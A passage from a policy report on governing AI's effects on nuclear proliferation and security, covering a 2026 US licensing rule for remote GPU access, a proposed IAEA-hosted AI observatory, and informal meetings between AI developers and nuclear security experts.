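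A US rule already partly implements He and Degtyarev's idea of controlling computing power, though not for nuclear reasons. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), explained that the rule aims to stop customers from getting around chip controls by renting computers in third countries.

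Such a rule could slow a country that wants to train its own large models. It would do little to stop weapons calculations, since American scientists designed thermonuclear weapons with computers far weaker than an ordinary laptop. Running a small surrogate takes even less computing power. Tighter limits on computing would therefore hinder fusion researchers more than they would hinder a weapons programme.

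### Watching for new risks

Verma and Williams propose a global AI observatory for the nuclear sector, which would track how AI is entering nuclear work and try to predict its effects on safety, security and safeguards. It could notice developments that existing rules do not cover, such as an AI-discovered enrichment method or much smaller fusion drivers, and alert people who can act, but it would not close any proliferation route by itself.

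The burden on researchers would be mostly paperwork if the observatory relied on published work and voluntary reports. But companies would have little reason to report a sensitive discovery, and a public report could draw attention to it. The observatory would need a confidential way to pass such findings to governments. The IAEA has the technical knowledge and could host the observatory, though some member states might object to the agency tracking research that their agreements do not require them to declare.

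Regular, informal meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts, with nobody quoted by name, would be quicker to set up. Lackner and Kara (2025) propose these meetings in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*. The proposal came out of the Vienna Center's 2025 workshops, which the Frontier Model Forum funded. Lackner and Kara argue that few people understand both fields, so either group working alone is likely to misjudge the risk.

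The meetings would mainly help to prevent theft and sabotage. Developers could learn which questions about a plant's layout should worry them, and plant operators could learn what current models can do. A model might fill in passages that a regulator has blacked out in public documents, so Lackner and Kara want countries to reconsider how much they publish about nuclear sites. Publishing less could make it harder for local residents and independent scientists, who use the same documents, to check whether a plant is safe.

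Nobody could enforce agreements made at the meetings, and careless developers would be the least likely to attend. Lackner and Kara accept that most of the work will fall on the nuclear side, partly because of open-weight models. The meetings would also leave out state weapons programmes. Including them would require people with security clearances, whom NNSA and its counterparts in other nuclear-weapon states could provide.

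A wider agreement looks distant, since the NPT's 2026 review conference ended without a consensus document and so without a common position on AI. For now, the IAEA's Board, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and individual governments are better placed to make changes because each can revise its own lists and conditions without renegotiating the treaty.
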